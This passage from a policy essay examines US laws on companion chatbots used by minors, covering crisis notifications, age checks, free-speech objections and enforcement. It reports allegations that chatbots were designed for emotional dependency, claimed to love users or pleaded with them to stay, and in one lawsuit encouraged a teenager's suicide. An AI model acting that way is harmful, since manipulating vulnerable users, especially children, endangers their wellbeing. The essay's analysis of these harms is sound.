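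SB 1119 also requires a company to act if it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. It must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. It doesn't have to notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. It must also tell children with linked accounts, in advance, that a parent may hear about such conversations. The warning is honest, but some teenagers confide in a chatbot because it won't tell their parents, and they may stop.

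These protections need data, so protecting children in a crisis is sometimes incompatible with minimising data. A company can't detect a suicidal message without scanning messages, and SB 1119 requires it to keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. Such records can help a family find out what happened, but they are also among the most sensitive a company could hold, and the law prevents the company from deleting the account while they exist.

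### Age checks

Rules that protect only minors give companies a reason to find out which users are minors. The crudest way is to ask everyone for an identity document, which would link users' legal names to their private conversations. Some Reddit users reasonably objected to handing over an ID "just to talk to imaginary characters".

New York's law in effect treats every user as a minor until the company has checked their age. A user's word is enough to establish that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't depend on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards and may not use it for anything else. These safeguards are good as written, but users can't see whether a company has deleted their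 information.

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that the age check contradicts the bill's standard of "actual knowledge". The two can be reconciled in the final text, which makes a company liable if it has not carried out a proper check or if it knows that the user is a minor. If a sixteen-year-old fools a proper check and the company has no other knowledge of her age, it seems the company would not be liable.

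California's approach is less intrusive. Companies there can rely on an age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store passes on, so the chatbot company never sees a document. They can also skip the check and give every user the protections meant for children. The maker of a general assistant might well choose that option for many features, since adults who want help with practical tasks lose nothing if the chatbot doesn't claim to love them, but it would remove the main attraction of a romantic companion.

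*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the KIDS Act would also apply its protections unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. Children under 13 could not open their own accounts on most social media, but they could use chatbots if a parent enabled and controlled access.

That arrangement relies on parents knowing what their children do. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 French survey of 970 people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among children aged 11 and 12, 40% said they used general chatbots at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use. Parental controls are therefore useful alongside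 limits on design, but they are a poor replacement for those limits.

### Free expression and access to support

Technology companies object that laws like New York's restrict speech. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague language raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment, according to Brinsa. American courts have generally been more willing to let governments require factual notices from businesses than ban opinions or emotional expression. The objection is therefore stronger against S9051B's ban on chatbots expressing opinions or emotions to minors than against rules that require notices.

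Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Even if nobody is speaking when a model generates a sentence, companies can argue that they express themselves through the model's design, and users can argue that they have a right to receive its output. Rules against false claims should survive these arguments more easily than rules against opinions or praise, because a company has little legitimate interest in, for example, telling a child that its software is alive.

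The other serious objection is that children will lose access to helpful tools. Tech:NYC warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools. The Business Council argued that the earlier version of the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. Both groups represent businesses that would have to comply, but the incentive they describe is real, because excluding minors may be cheaper than improving the chatbot if one stray reply could cost a company $25,000.

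Emotional support is a harder case. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys acknowledge both the reported benefits for loneliness and mental health and the suicides and other harms that people have linked to these products. On the trial evidence, most users would lose little if a chatbot became less affectionate, since warmth lifted mood briefly but brought no lasting improvement. But a child in an abusive home may have fewer other sources of support than the average trial participant. SB 1119 allows for this by stating that its bans do not stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. New York's law has no equivalent passage.

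A chatbot can still be kind within these limits. It can respond seriously to a child's fear, help her describe it and suggest an adult to tell, without claiming to feel anything. Supporters of the New York law make this distinction. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill as a ban on features that simulate companionship, not on chatbots as such. But a company deciding what to release will look at the statute and its penalties, and the statute doesn't mark the boundary clearly.

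The change itself could also hurt existing users. When the New York law takes effect on 1 January, teenagers may find that a chatbot they have confided in for a year has suddenly become impersonal, much as Replika's users did in 2023. The law doesn't require companies to warn them. To limit the distress, companies could announce the change in advance, explain it plainly and let users keep a copy of their conversations.

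### Enforcement so far

American authorities have mostly asked questions or made allegations. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, profit from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. LexisNexis dates the start of the inquiry to the week before a congressional debate on 16 September. The agency issued the orders under a power to study industries, and they do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

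In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika's maker, Luka, alleging that the company advertised the chatbot deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. Such a complaint does not oblige the FTC to act. The Italian fine against Luka does rest on a regulator's findings, but those concern data protection, not simulated affection.

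The largest American case began in October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had broken state consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, as Levy reports. Matthew and Maria Raine have also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide. Filing these lawsuits does not prove their claims.

The states' suit matters for adults because it relies on general consumer protection law, which covers them too, rather than on the new chatbot statutes. That law may also be less vulnerable to political change. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but a federal law overriding state AI rules might leave older laws against deceiving customers in place.

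Deception cases are easiest to win when a person at the company approved a false statement. Replika's app store listing promised that it "genuinely cares about you", and a court could ask who wrote the claim and what they knew. It is harder to hold a company responsible for a sentence that a model produced once in a private conversation. For that, states would need internal records showing that the company had seen its chatbot generate declarations of love or pleas to stay, knew how to prevent them, and released the product anyway.
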